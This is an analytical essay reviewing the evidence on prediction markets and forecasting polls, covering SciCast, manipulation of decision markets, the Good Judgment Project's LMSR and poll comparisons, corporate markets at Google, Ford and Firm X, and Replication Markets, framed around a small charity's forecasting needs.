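The evidence on SciCast's accuracy is weaker than the figures on its activity. According to IARPA's summary, SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by "up to 40%". That is its best result, and the average could be much lower. Twardy, who led the project, reports an average error of 0.3 on 619 completed questions, and 0.1 with prizes, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.5. Two common measures fit that scale. If he means the average distance between forecast and outcome, 0.3 corresponds to putting 70% on the right answer. If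 he means the squared error added up over both answers, it corresponds to about 61%. The improvement with prizes is large, but the questions that closed while prizes were offered may have been easier. Both sources are summaries by people with a stake in the project, so they are weaker evidence than published scores that outsiders can check against each question. Neither source shows how much the links between questions contributed to accuracy.

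The encyclopedia article *SciCast* reports that the site stopped operating when it lost its main funding, from IARPA, and that a plan to reopen in autumn 2015 with a new sponsor had failed by January 2016.

### Bets that depend on a decision

Conditional bets seem ideal for choosing between actions. Suppose the charity can pay the contractor for either a second crane or a night shift. In a decision market, it would run one market on whether the bridge will open on time given the crane and another given the night shift. It would then pay for the option whose market has the higher price and cancel all bets in the other market.

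Choosing the option with the higher market price can reward traders for causing the wrong decision. Suppose the crane market stands at 50% and the night-shift market at 80%, with *b* at $100 in each, and an analyst knows that the true chances are 80% with the crane and 85% with the night shift. If she corrects both prices, the charity chooses the night shift and cancels her bet on the crane, so her expected profit is 84 cents. If she instead raises the crane to 80% and lowers the night shift to 79%, the charity buys the crane and cancels her bet on the night shift. She loses nothing on the canceled bet and expects to earn $19.27 on the crane.

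A crane-hire firm with no information could use the same trick. If it pushes the night-shift price down far enough to win the contract, it gets its stake back. It therefore loses money only if the manipulation fails, whereas a manipulator in an ordinary market loses on average whenever he pushes the price away from the truth. Other traders can stop the firm by restoring the price, and they profit if the charity then chooses the night shift. But if the only informed trader is an analyst who checks the market once a month, the charity may sign the contract before she sees the false price.

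The charity can restore the incentive to trade honestly by choosing partly at random. It might choose the action with the higher price nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, then divide every gain and loss by the probability of choosing that action. The analyst's expected profit from each market is then the same whichever action has the higher price, so she does best by correcting both markets. But choosing the lower-priced action multiplies all payments by ten, which raises the charity's maximum loss on a question that opened at 50% from $69 to $693. The charity must also be willing to pay for the worse action one time in ten.

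Even honest conditional prices can mislead a reader who wants to know what an action would cause. Return to the city's permit, and suppose that half of all such projects fall behind schedule and that the city permits night work only on those:

| State of the project | Chance of opening on time without night work | With night work |
|---|---|---|
| Behind schedule | 20% | 40% |
| On schedule | 80% | 90% |

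Night work raises the chance of an on-time opening whether or not the project is in trouble. Yet a perfectly accurate market would put that chance at 40% if the city grants the permit and 80% if it refuses, because a granted permit is a sign that the project is in trouble. A reader who mistook the 40-point gap for the effect of night work would oppose the permit. If the city granted permits by coin toss, the prices would be 65% with a permit and 50% without one, and the 15-point gap would be the average benefit of night work.

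WiseQ's prices raise the same difficulty. On 4 October 2012, the morning after the first presidential debate, they implied that Romney had a 17% chance of winning the election and a 41% chance if he won Ohio. Dudík and colleagues suggest that such figures could help campaigns decide where to spend money. Part of the difference comes from Ohio's electoral votes, but a Romney victory there would also have been evidence that he was doing better than expected across the country. Advertising that won only Ohio would not have brought him that wider support.

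The charity can avoid this error if it decides at random whether to buy the crane, or if it uses no information that traders lack. Suppose the site manager privately warns the charity about delays, and the charity buys a crane only after a warning. Traders who know this will rightly lower the price of an on-time opening given a crane. If the charity published the manager's reports before trading closed, traders could account for the delays under both options, and the difference between the prices would be closer to the crane's actual effect.

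## Experiments against order books, polls and individual scoring

Some of the first experiments with linked markets were done for the Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon-funded plan to let traders forecast political instability in the Middle East. It would have needed about a hundred basic questions, plus bets on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. Hanson, who worked on the plan, writes in the Overcoming Bias post *At Loooooong Last* that the team tested its designs on small groups in a laboratory.

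Ledyard and colleagues gave each participant different information about several yes-or-no variables, a few of them correlated. They compared separate markets on each variable, a combinatorial call market, a combinatorial market maker, individuals forecasting alone under a scoring rule, and two ways of pooling those individuals' forecasts. They tested groups of three people with three variables (eight joint outcomes) and groups of six people with eight variables (256 joint outcomes).

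In the larger setting, participants had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, or about seven seconds of one person's attention per price. Hanson reports that the combinatorial market maker was the most accurate. He invented that market maker, so replication would be useful. Ledyard's next experiment, with different colleagues, only partly supported his result.

### Three students and some coins

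In *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments* (Healy, Ledyard and colleagues, 2008), groups of three Caltech students, who earned about $35 each, tried to forecast coin flips. In the simple task, the experimenters picked one of two coins at random. One coin landed heads 20% of the time and the other 40%. Each student privately saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group had to forecast another flip. Before the students see any flips, the right forecast for heads is 30%. If the group sees nine flips in total and four are heads, it rises to 36%.

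The complex task used three coins, two of which tended to land alike. The students knew how the coins behaved but not which was which, and they had to give a probability for each of the eight possible results.

Healy and colleagues compared an order book, an LMSR, a pari-mutuel system and an iterated poll. In the pari-mutuel system, as at a racetrack, everyone who bought a ticket on the right outcome shared the pot. In the poll, three students each reported probabilities, saw the group's average and reported again, for five rounds. All three then received the same payment, based on the logarithmic score of the final average.

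| | Order book | LMSR | Pari-mutuel | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, simple task | 0.262 | 0.419 | 0.295 | 0.266 |
| Average error, complex task | 0.696 | 0.527 | 0.605 | 0.418 |
| Complex periods in which the forecast pointed the wrong way | 13 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 7 of 23 | 3 of 32 |
| Complex periods in which the forecast beat one made without seeing any flips | 0% | 25% | 4% | 31% |

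The error is the distance between the group's forecast and the forecast that all the flips together would justify. The LMSR did worst on the simple task, but gaps this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if it were really as good as the order book or the poll. On the complex task, both the LMSR and the poll clearly beat the order book. The poll's lead over the LMSR could easily be luck (*p* = 0.32). The published version, *Prediction Markets* (2010), reports as its main result that the poll beat the order book when information was complex.

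The order book failed on the complex task because three people could not attend to eight securities. They made 2.6 trades a minute, down from 5.0 on the simple task, and nearly half of those trades were in the two most active securities. Two of the eight outcomes had probabilities that did not depend on which coin was which, 32% for three tails and about 5% for three heads. Any student who worked this out could have profited from a wrong price without private information, yet the order book's prices for these two outcomes were further off than any other mechanism's. In the pari-mutuel system, nobody bought a ticket in 9 of the 32 complex periods.

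The poll did well partly because averaging limits how much one confused person can distort the forecast, whereas the last trader sets the final LMSR price. On the simple task, the last LMSR trader left a worse-than-average forecast in 18 of 32 periods. The last individual report in the poll was worse than average in 28 periods, but the group's combined forecast was worse than average in only 8.

The students also had no reason to mislead each other in the poll, since they all received the same payment. Healy and colleagues counted students who first moved the forecast away from the evidence and then back towards it. They found 14 in the order book, 12 in the pari-mutuel system, 5 in the LMSR and 3 in the poll. Some of these students may have been confused rather than bluffing.

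However, paying every analyst the same amount costs a sponsor as much as scoring each one separately. It also gives each analyst a reason to let someone else call the contractor, because an analyst who does nothing earns as much as the one who calls.

The experiment is too small to settle the ranking. The same three students stayed together for eight periods, so each mechanism's 32 periods on a task came from only four groups, and one confused student could affect a quarter of the results. The tasks were also very hard. Even with the poll, most groups on the complex task would have forecast better by ignoring the flips they had seen.

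Klingert and Meyer (2018), in *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms*, point out that the LMSR's poor result on the simple task conflicts with Ledyard and colleagues' findings. They simulated LMSR and order-book markets with artificial traders, whose behaviour they checked against data from the 2006 laboratory study of manipulation. The LMSR produced more trades and steadier prices than the order book. Which mechanism was more accurate depended on the traders' strategies and on how information was spread among them.

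Klingert and Meyer also object that groups of three to six are smaller than most prediction markets. The small group size matters less to a charity with five analysts, but it leaves unresolved how the LMSR performs on real questions that stay open for months.

### LMSR against order book on 147 real questions

The Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to an LMSR market. Both groups traded on the same 147 questions about geopolitics, economics and public health. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) believe this is the first large randomized experiment to compare the two designs.

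Each trader started with $10,000 in play money. The researchers scored each day's closing price with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of a probability forecast over all possible answers. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5, and a forecast that puts 100% on a wrong answer scores 2.

The LMSR averaged 0.211, 14% lower than the order book's 0.245. On a yes-or-no question, that is like putting 67.5% on the right answer instead of 65%. If the two designs were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large about once in forty experiments.

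Atanasov and colleagues then examined where the order book had forecast less accurately than the LMSR. The two markets scored about the same on questions with many traders. The order book's worst results relative to the LMSR came on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But the number of traders correlated only weakly (0.17) with the difference in scores. Traders also chose their own questions, so the questions with few traders may have differed in other ways.

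The same explanation fits the timing of the LMSR's lead, which in the researchers' statistical model fell from about 0.043 when a question opened to 0.009 just before it closed. Traders have little reason to post offers months before they can collect, and an order book with few offers attracts still fewer traders.

The two markets received about the same number of orders, roughly 300 per question. Some offers in an order book never find a taker, so this is consistent with Kittlitz's claim that a market maker increases trading tenfold. But with that many orders, neither market was very thin. The typical LMSR question had 74 traders, about fifteen times the charity's staff. If the advantage keeps growing as traders become scarcer, the charity would gain more than 14%, but the experiment can't confirm this.

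### LMSR against prediction polls

In a prediction poll, people report probabilities, and the organisers score each person and combine the reports statistically. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), an earlier comparison from the same project, covered 261 events and more than 2,400 participants. Order-book prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll's forecasts. But polls in which people worked in teams beat the order book once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and better forecasters, and corrected the result for systematic errors. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions, as was the LMSR's lead over the order book.

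The project therefore tested team polls against an LMSR in its fourth season, on 136 questions. It ran each system twice, once with ordinary forecasters and once with an elite who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. There were 404 ordinary forecasters in the LMSR and 430 in the polls, against 122 and 139 elite ones. The average Brier scores were:

| | LMSR | Team polls, full statistical method | Team polls, simple average |
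|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.228 |
| Elite forecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 | 0.166 |

With the full statistical method, the polls outperformed the LMSR by an average of 0.015. Atanasov and colleagues call this a tie because the difference is not statistically significant. But within the usual margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.035 in favour of the polls to only 0.005 in favour of the market, so the polls may well have a real advantage.

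Poll members could also discuss the questions with their teammates, while traders worked alone. This discussion may explain part of the polls' lead, and a sponsor could offer it to traders too. The assignment also wasn't random among the elite forecasters, because most of those who returned from earlier elite teams chose to stay in the polls.

The full statistical method pushes the combined forecast away from 50%, because averages tend to be too cautious. With the setting the project used for ordinary teams, an average of 70% becomes 78%. When the researchers applied the milder elite setting to the elite market's prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156. The same setting would have given the best scores for the previous season's LMSR, so a sponsor could have chosen it in advance.

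The LMSR's prices were probably underconfident in part because its liquidity parameter, *b*, was high. The project set *b* at 250 on every question, and shares paid $100. A trader who spent her entire $10,000 on one question could raise its price from 50% to only 66.5%. Atanasov and colleagues suggest a lower *b* as another remedy, although they couldn't test it on trades that had already taken place.

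### Selecting the forecasters

Using elite forecasters improved the Brier score by an average of 0.045, or 21%, three times the gap between polls and markets. The elite groups were more accurate even though the ordinary groups were more than three times as large. A simple average of the elite polls scored 0.166, better than the 0.203 from the full statistical method applied to ordinary forecasters.

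The two kinds of forecaster were about equally well calibrated. The elite forecasters did better because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

A few elite forecasters were enough. The researchers recalculated the elite polls' simple average using only two of the ten teams, or 24 to 28 people, on 136 questions. The score worsened from 0.166 to 0.176, still well ahead of all 430 ordinary forecasters. But the average elite forecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made more than five forecasts on each. The charity's analysts, who each know something about 20 of the 200 questions, could not match that coverage.

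The elite forecasters had been more accurate in the past, but they also worked alongside one another, and the project invited them to workshops at its expense. Some of the 21% may come from this treatment. The project needed thousands of participants and several seasons of questions to find these forecasters. A charity with five analysts has too few to select a top 2%, but it could recruit people who have already proved themselves elsewhere.

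Polls make it easier than markets do to identify good forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. One large bet can decide a trader's rank for the season, while a poll averages a forecaster's score over many questions. But when the project moved its best traders into elite polls, they forecast as well as newcomers who had qualified through polls, although there were only 21 such traders.

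### What a market adds

A poll is simpler for forecasters, who type in a probability without thinking about shares or prices, but the organiser has to decide how to combine their forecasts. The full statistical method for ordinary teams used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question and gave the best forecaster about 16 times the weight of a typical one. The researchers tuned these settings on three earlier seasons. A charity starting its first poll has no such data, and the simple average did worse than the LMSR with ordinary forecasters.

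In a laboratory experiment reported in *Aggregation mechanisms for crowd predictions* (Palan, Huber and Senninger, 2019), order-book prices were also clearly more accurate than the mean or median of participants' forecasts. Participants each knew different parts of the relevant information. The experiment did not include an automated market maker.

An LMSR needs no separate method for discarding old forecasts. Suppose all five analysts have put the bridge at 50%, and one then learns something that justifies 95%. A poll that averages everyone's latest report rises to 59% and stays there until her colleagues log in. In an LMSR with *b* at $20, she can move the price to 95% herself by staking $46. But if she has misread the news, the market forecast will be much further off than the poll's average, and her colleagues may not correct it for a month.

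Traders also decide how much to influence the market's forecast. An analyst who knows nothing about the bridge can stay out of the market, and one who has good evidence can bet more. A poll can provide part of this flexibility by letting people skip questions. The Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question the average score of those who answered it, so a person who expected to do worse than average had no reason to guess. But if a poll weights all reports equally, a hunch counts as much as a carefully researched forecast.

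Showing traders the current price can spread mistakes as well as information. Mantovani and Filippin (2026) compared order books with call markets in a laboratory. Prices in the order book were closer to the traders' average belief, but the traders had revised their beliefs towards the prices they saw rather than towards the truth, so their agreement was not evidence that the price was right. The same could happen with an LMSR, which also shows everyone the current price. A poll can avoid this by hiding the group's forecast until each person has reported, but this also prevents people from learning from one another.

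The charity can fix its budget under either system. With an LMSR, the limit was $1,386 for 200 questions with *b* at $10. In its later seasons, the Good Judgment Project gave a $250 gift certificate to everyone who made at least 25 forecasts, and $100 more to those returning from an earlier season. Five new analysts would cost $1,250 at that rate, but they would earn nothing extra for doing research. The project paid its traders and poll members in the same way, so the near tie between LMSRs and polls doesn't show whether tying real money to each forecast would have favoured the market.

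## Use inside companies

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters had little stake in the events they forecast. Employees who forecast their own company's deadlines and sales may have managers to please and friends on the projects in question. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined how well markets forecast under these conditions at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials that they call Firm X. Many of the details, including the figures on participation, appear in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets*:

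| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Mechanism | Order book | LMSR | LMSR |
| Who could trade | All employees | Marketing, engineering and design staff | 58 hand-picked employees |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Trades per trader | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Trades per question | 262 | 62 | 9 |
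| Rewards | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates, by lottery | Publicity for the best traders |

Google mostly asked about its quarterly goals, such as the number of Gmail users or a product's launch date. About a third of its questions were just for fun, to draw people in. Ford asked about weekly sales of six models and about whether focus groups would like proposed car features. Firm X asked almost entirely about outside events, including elections, unemployment and the price of spandex in China.

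Ford and Firm X used Inkling's LMSR software, while Google used an order book with no automated market maker. The companies differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show which mechanism forecasts better. The comparison also can't test the claim by Consensus Point, a software vendor, that a market maker brings at least ten times as many trades. Google had more trades per question than Ford or Firm X, but it also invited its whole workforce and offered the largest prizes.

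Firm X most resembles the charity, which has few analysts and hundreds of questions. Many of Firm X's questions had several possible answers, each with its own share, and each share traded only three times on average.

### Markets against company experts

Ford's expert issued an official sales forecast 11 days before each week began. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared 78 of these forecasts with the market's forecasts from just before the expert's came out. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower, so its typical error was about 14% smaller. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten (*p* = 0.104).

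The expert's forecast still contained information that the market's lacked. In the combination that best predicted sales, the market's forecast had a weight of 0.67 and the expert's had 0.38. Very few traders had seen the official forecast, so Ford could probably have improved on both forecasts by combining them.

Google and Firm X had no formal forecasts to compare with market prices, so the researchers inferred forecasts from the thresholds in the questions. For a question on the number of Gmail users, the product manager would divide the possible numbers into five ranges that she considered equally likely, and the researchers took the midpoint of the third range as her forecast. At Google, market prices from the first day of trading had a mean squared error 27% lower than these forecasts, slightly more than the maximum of 25% given in the published abstract. At Firm X, the error was 8%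 lower on questions with several ranges and 9% lower on questions with a single threshold. All three results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

But this was an easier test than the one at Ford. The experts who set the thresholds may have put less effort into them than Ford's expert put into an official forecast. Traders also saw the thresholds before trading, so they could start from the experts' opinions and correct them.

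At Firm X, the market maker also started from an expert's opinion, opening with equal prices for ranges that the expert had chosen to be equally likely. Firm X's prices showed almost no systematic bias, but there were only three trades per share, so some of the credit probably belongs to the expert. A sponsor with few traders should therefore choose thresholds and opening prices carefully, and can expect a handful of trades to improve the forecasts modestly.

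These three companies may also be better than average. *Corporate prediction markets work well, given time* (2015), a post on an economics blog, points out that markets that forecast badly are less likely to last long enough for anyone to study them, and that the researchers could use only companies willing to share their data.

### Optimism at Google

Google's traders were too optimistic about their own work. On questions about whether a project would finish on time, shares in the good outcome were overpriced by about 24 cents per dollar of payout. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and they were slightly pessimistic about outside events.

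Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they tended to bet on success, perhaps to impress management or because they believed in their projects. Some of the optimism was probably sincere, because it varied with Google's share price. After a 2% rise in the stock, shares in good outcomes cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual, and the effect disappeared within another day. Newly hired employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were also more optimistic, possibly because they had not yet learned that deadlines at Google were often goals rather than forecasts.

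Employees also influenced one another. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to trade alike, so their errors may not have averaged out.

Google's prices had a second fault, which looks like overreaction to news. A share priced 20 points above equal odds was overpriced by about 5 points on average. Ford's sales markets also moved too far from past sales at first.

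These biases had disappeared by the end of the period studied because experienced traders made money betting against them and unsuccessful traders tended to leave. Only 36% of the people who traded at Google in one quarter traded again in the next. In Ford's sales markets, 32% of those active in one week were active three weeks later. A company with hundreds of traders can improve its forecasts by losing the worst of them, but a charity with five analysts would soon run out of traders at these rates.

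At Firm X, 57 of the 58 people invited took part, and 97% of those who traded in one month were trading two months later, although there were no cash prizes. The organiser, who worked in strategic planning, wanted to teach colleagues to think in probabilities, which gave them a reason to continue even when their forecasts were poor.

### Ford's overpriced car features

In Ford's feature markets, employees predicted whether a focus group's interest in a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level at a given price. Focus groups are small and expensive, so Ford hoped that combining their results with employees' predictions would be more reliable. The draft covers 48 features during the first 15 days and estimates that features trading at 50% succeeded only about 26% of the time.

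Cowgill and Zitzewitz first suspected that the market maker caused the overpricing, because every feature had opened at 50% and too little trading could have left unattractive features near that price. To test this, they looked only at trades after the 25th on each feature, then after the 50th and the 100th. The overpricing was much the same each time. It also remained when they looked only at features that many people had bought and many had sold.

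They also measured how strongly prices stayed near 50%. If prices were accurate, a one-point difference in price between features would correspond to a one-percentage-point difference in how often they succeeded. In the first two trades on each feature, it corresponded to a seven-point difference. This fell to about two points by trades 11 to 25 and was still 1.8 after the hundredth trade. The opening price can therefore explain much of the early error, but the error stopped shrinking after about 25 trades.

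The researchers then sorted features by the proportion of earlier trades that were purchases. Features that divided employees almost never reached the required level of interest, though traders gave them a substantial chance of doing so. The most popular features had roughly accurate prices, whereas they would have been priced too low if prices had simply stuck to 50%. Employees seem to have overestimated how much customers would like a feature that only some of their colleagues liked.

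These tests don't completely rule out the opening price as a cause, because it can still bias the price at which cautious traders stop, and some employees may have taken 50% as a hint. Ford's sales markets and Firm X's markets used the same software without this problem, perhaps because their organisers chose better starting values. Ford could have started its feature markets at the proportion of earlier ideas that had succeeded with focus groups.

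After two weeks, Ford changed the rules so that shares paid according to the final market price instead of the focus group's response. Traders could then profit by guessing what their colleagues would pay, whether or not customers wanted the feature. Because of the change, the researchers also couldn't learn whether the forecasts would have improved with time. The published abstract mentions optimism only at Google, so the evidence on Ford's features comes from the draft alone.

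Ford said in a 2011 press release that trading in its feature markets had helped persuade it not to offer the vacuum cleaner or a Ford-branded bicycle carrier. Those decisions were probably safe, since a feature that looked unpromising even to overoptimistic employees was unlikely to succeed with customers.

### The work of running a market

Employees need reminders to trade, even when a market maker lets them trade at any time. Berg and Proebsting saw a burst of trading at Microsoft whenever they opened a market or sent a reminder, then very little until the next opening or reminder. They began rewarding people for visiting the website, whether or not they traded.

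Adam Siegel, a co-founder of Inkling, describes a similar pattern in The Journal of Prediction Markets. Typically, 65% to 75% of the people a company invites sign up. A few become fanatics, many make a few trades a month, and the rest trade once or twice and stop.

According to Siegel, running a market takes one or two people 8 to 12 hours a week for the first three months, and usually 2 to 4 hours a week after that. They write questions, send out news and analyse the results. Even if one person did it all, the first year would take 182 to 312 hours. At $30 an hour, that would cost the charity $5,460 to $9,360, well above the $1,386 that it risks on its 200 questions.

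Siegel also advises against opening 20 markets for only 100 people, and recommends at least 15 to 20 traders for each question. Firm X did not follow this kind of advice and still got good forecasts, though it had chosen its traders and thresholds carefully. Inkling compared prices with outcomes in more than 7,000 of its public and private markets and found that they roughly matched, with the largest gap at prices between 40% and 50%. Inkling sells software and so had an interest in a favorable result, but its comparison included many customers who had written their own questions.

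Writing useful questions is difficult. Some of Inkling's customers asked whether their company should invest in a technology, but no one can check the answer to that kind of question. One consumer products manufacturer needed about a year to overcome resistance from management, and then had to learn which questions would produce forecasts that decision makers could use.

### Why companies closed accurate markets

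When the Google and Ford study was published, the economics blog Marginal Revolution announced it under the heading *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Hanson replied that this depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued their markets. The published study confirms that both companies' markets had closed by then. The exchange appears in *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015), a post on another economics blog.

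Companies often close their internal prediction markets. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a review for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) found more than two dozen large organisations that had tried prediction markets, most of them only briefly. A former member of the Good Judgment Project reports the same pattern in the post *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*. Yagudin and his co-authors are much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why.

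One reason company markets close is that they often depend on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended when its academic collaboration did, and Google's ended after its main advocates left. If nobody has to use the forecasts, a company can easily drop the market when the person who writes the questions takes another job.

Managers may also dislike what the market reveals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to close or limit its activities after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a famous failure, though they say they cannot name it. An executive may prefer that nobody measure a project's prospects before launch, especially if they are poor. She may also already know about the trouble and worry that news of it will discourage the staff.

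Middle managers have their own reasons to object. The economist Paul Rhode, commenting on Siegel's article, argues that managers get power from information that only they control. He recalls a small market at Microsoft in which programmers bet on whether their own project would meet its deadline. He understood why senior managers wanted to know, but thought such a market undermined the authority of the manager who had set the deadline.

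Firm X avoided most of this conflict by asking about outside events, and its markets ran for at least five years. The charity's bridge question is similar, because a forecast of delay would embarrass the contractor rather than the charity's own managers.

Legal risk kept companies from running markets on some of the most valuable questions. If employees at a listed company can see a reliable forecast of its revenue, they may have inside information that restricts their trading in its shares. Google therefore ran no markets on its advertising revenue. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, made a similar point about acquisitions in an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

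Even an accurate forecast on a permitted question is of little use if it changes no decision. In one example where a forecast did, Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders expected it to fail again. After seeing this forecast, a senior manager announced changes to the plan, and Google filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether markets helped projects succeed by randomly choosing which goals would have markets. They gave up because Google had too few suitable goals for the test to detect any plausible effect.

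Yagudin and colleagues suggest that managers might not notice a market's benefit even if it existed. Decisions that were 20% better would be valuable, but an executive who makes a few large decisions a year would struggle to see the difference, while the weekly work of running the market would be obvious. A sponsor can make a market more likely to help by asking beforehand what each answer would change, as an article from INFORMS (2011), a professional society for operations research, recommends. The article also suggests using statistics instead of a market when good historical data exist. Ford's market for forecasting sales is a partial exception, since it may have beaten an expert who had plenty of such data.

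### Google tries again

A group of Google employees launched a second internal market in 2020. Schwarz and Taylor (2021) report in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* that over 10,000 employees made more than 175,000 predictions about Covid-19, engineering milestones and technology trends.

The new market made trading simpler but still had no automated market maker. An employee entered a range of probabilities and how confident she was in it. The software turned this into offers to buy and sell and matched them with her colleagues' offers. Google let successful forecasters make larger bets, and moderators checked every question employees proposed. On the first 200 yes-or-no questions, outcomes matched the forecasts fairly well.

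Although the forecasts were again accurate, employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten had seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to them when making decisions. The most popular use seemed to be finding out when everyone would have to return to the office.

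## Markets on whether research findings replicate

A finding replicates if repeating the study with new participants or new data gives the same result. Most findings never get this test because repeating a study costs so much. Asking people whether a finding would replicate is far cheaper.

Between August 2019 and mid-2020, Replication Markets collected forecasts of whether about 3,000 published findings would replicate. Its organisers expected researchers to test only about one in thirty of these findings. The project is the largest documented case of a subsidized market maker covering many questions with few traders. It was part of SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the American military research agency, funded to find out how far it could rely on social science.

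### Earlier markets on 103 findings

Four smaller projects had already tried the idea. Academics filled in a survey about findings that other researchers were about to retest, then traded on the same findings in LMSR markets for up to two weeks. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled the results:

| Source of the findings | Findings | Replicated | Average market forecast | Markets right | Surveys right |
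|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics journals | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |

The markets put more forecasts on the correct side of 50% than the surveys did, but that lead could easily be luck. Market prices were also closer to the outcomes on average (an error of 0.384, against 0.423 for the surveys), and that difference is very unlikely to be chance. Gordon (2019) reports a Brier score of 0.192 for the markets, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%.

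Predicting that a finding would replicate only if its p-value was 0.005 or less would have been right about 75 times out of 103, the same as the markets. A study's p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Findings at or below that threshold replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28%. Market prices probably contained some further information, since they correlated more strongly with the outcomes than this rule did (0.58 against 0.46).

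Traders were also too optimistic. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, but so did 25 of the other 72. Some of those 25 effects may be real, and the repeat studies may have been too small to detect them. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found similar optimism in later markets, which forecast that 70% of the findings would replicate when 57% did.

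### Three thousand claims in ten rounds

*Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) sets out the plan for Replication Markets. Each month the team would take one claim from each of about 300 papers, run surveys on the claims for a week, and then open LMSR markets on them for two weeks.

The opening price depended on the original p-value. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 80%, those between 0.001 and 0.01 at 40%, and the rest at 30%. In his blog post *Aschwanden's teaser subtitle*, Twardy says this rule alone had been 60% to 70% accurate. The project therefore didn't have to reward traders for information anyone could read off the paper.

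Each trader received 300 points per round, plus up to 30% more for taking part regularly, and unspent points expired when the round closed. The market maker used base-2 logarithms with *b* set to 100, equivalent to a *b* of about 144 with natural logarithms. Raising a price from 40% to 60% cost 58.5 points, so a trader could make about five such corrections among 300 claims.

Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, report that about 150 participants were active after the first two rounds. If each spent 300 points, the average claim received 150 points, enough to raise its price from 40% to 79% if everyone agreed. The four earlier projects had averaged 76 trades per finding, and 90% of the improvement in their prices came within the first 69 trades. Replication Markets had half as many active traders as claims, so each trader would have had to trade on about 150 claims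 per round to match the earlier average of 76 trades.

One person could therefore have a large influence. Alvaro de Menard (2020), in *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It*, says that he skimmed 2,578 of the papers for about two and a half minutes each, or roughly 107 hours. He had no relevant qualifications, but he finished first in six of the ten market rounds. He thought predicting replication was easy because weak papers had obvious faults, such as a tiny sample and a p-value just below the usual 0.05 cutoff.

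Twardy, who led the project, concedes that its markets were noisy. He advised traders to check whether a price came from many people trading against each other or from one wild trade, and to reverse any wild trades.

### Paying on a random sample

If researchers tested a claim, a YES share was worth one point if the claim replicated, and a NO share was worth one point if it failed. Both shares were worthless if nobody tested the claim. The team planned to divide about $9,000 per round among traders in proportion to their points.

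With about 100 direct replications planned for 3,000 claims, each share had roughly a one in thirty chance of paying anything. These low odds need not distort a trader's choices if every claim is equally likely to be tested, because they reduce the expected reward on every claim by the same factor, and that factor cancels when the team divides a fixed prize pool.

The low odds that researchers would test any given claim made a trader's earnings unpredictable. A trader who put her points into five claims had an 84% chance that none of them would be tested. Spreading the points over fifty claims reduced that risk to 18%, but left her only six points for each, enough to move a price from 40% to about 42%. A cautious trader therefore had reason to make many small corrections instead of a few large ones.

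Incentives are distorted when traders can guess which claims researchers will test. Suppose an online experiment has a 10% chance of being tested and a long field study has a 1% chance. The same insight is then worth ten times as much on the experiment, so traders will neglect the field study. Liu and colleagues propose the same remedy as for decision markets, which is to divide each payment by the chance of a test. The sponsor would pay ten times the usual amount on the online experiment and a hundred times on the field study. This works as long as every claim has some chance of being tested.

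The same correction lets a sponsor use the prices to decide what to test. The Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* describes one such decision market, in which 83% of the studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with 33% of those with the lowest. The gap is wide, but there were only 26 studies, and extreme cases are easier to tell apart than those in the middle.

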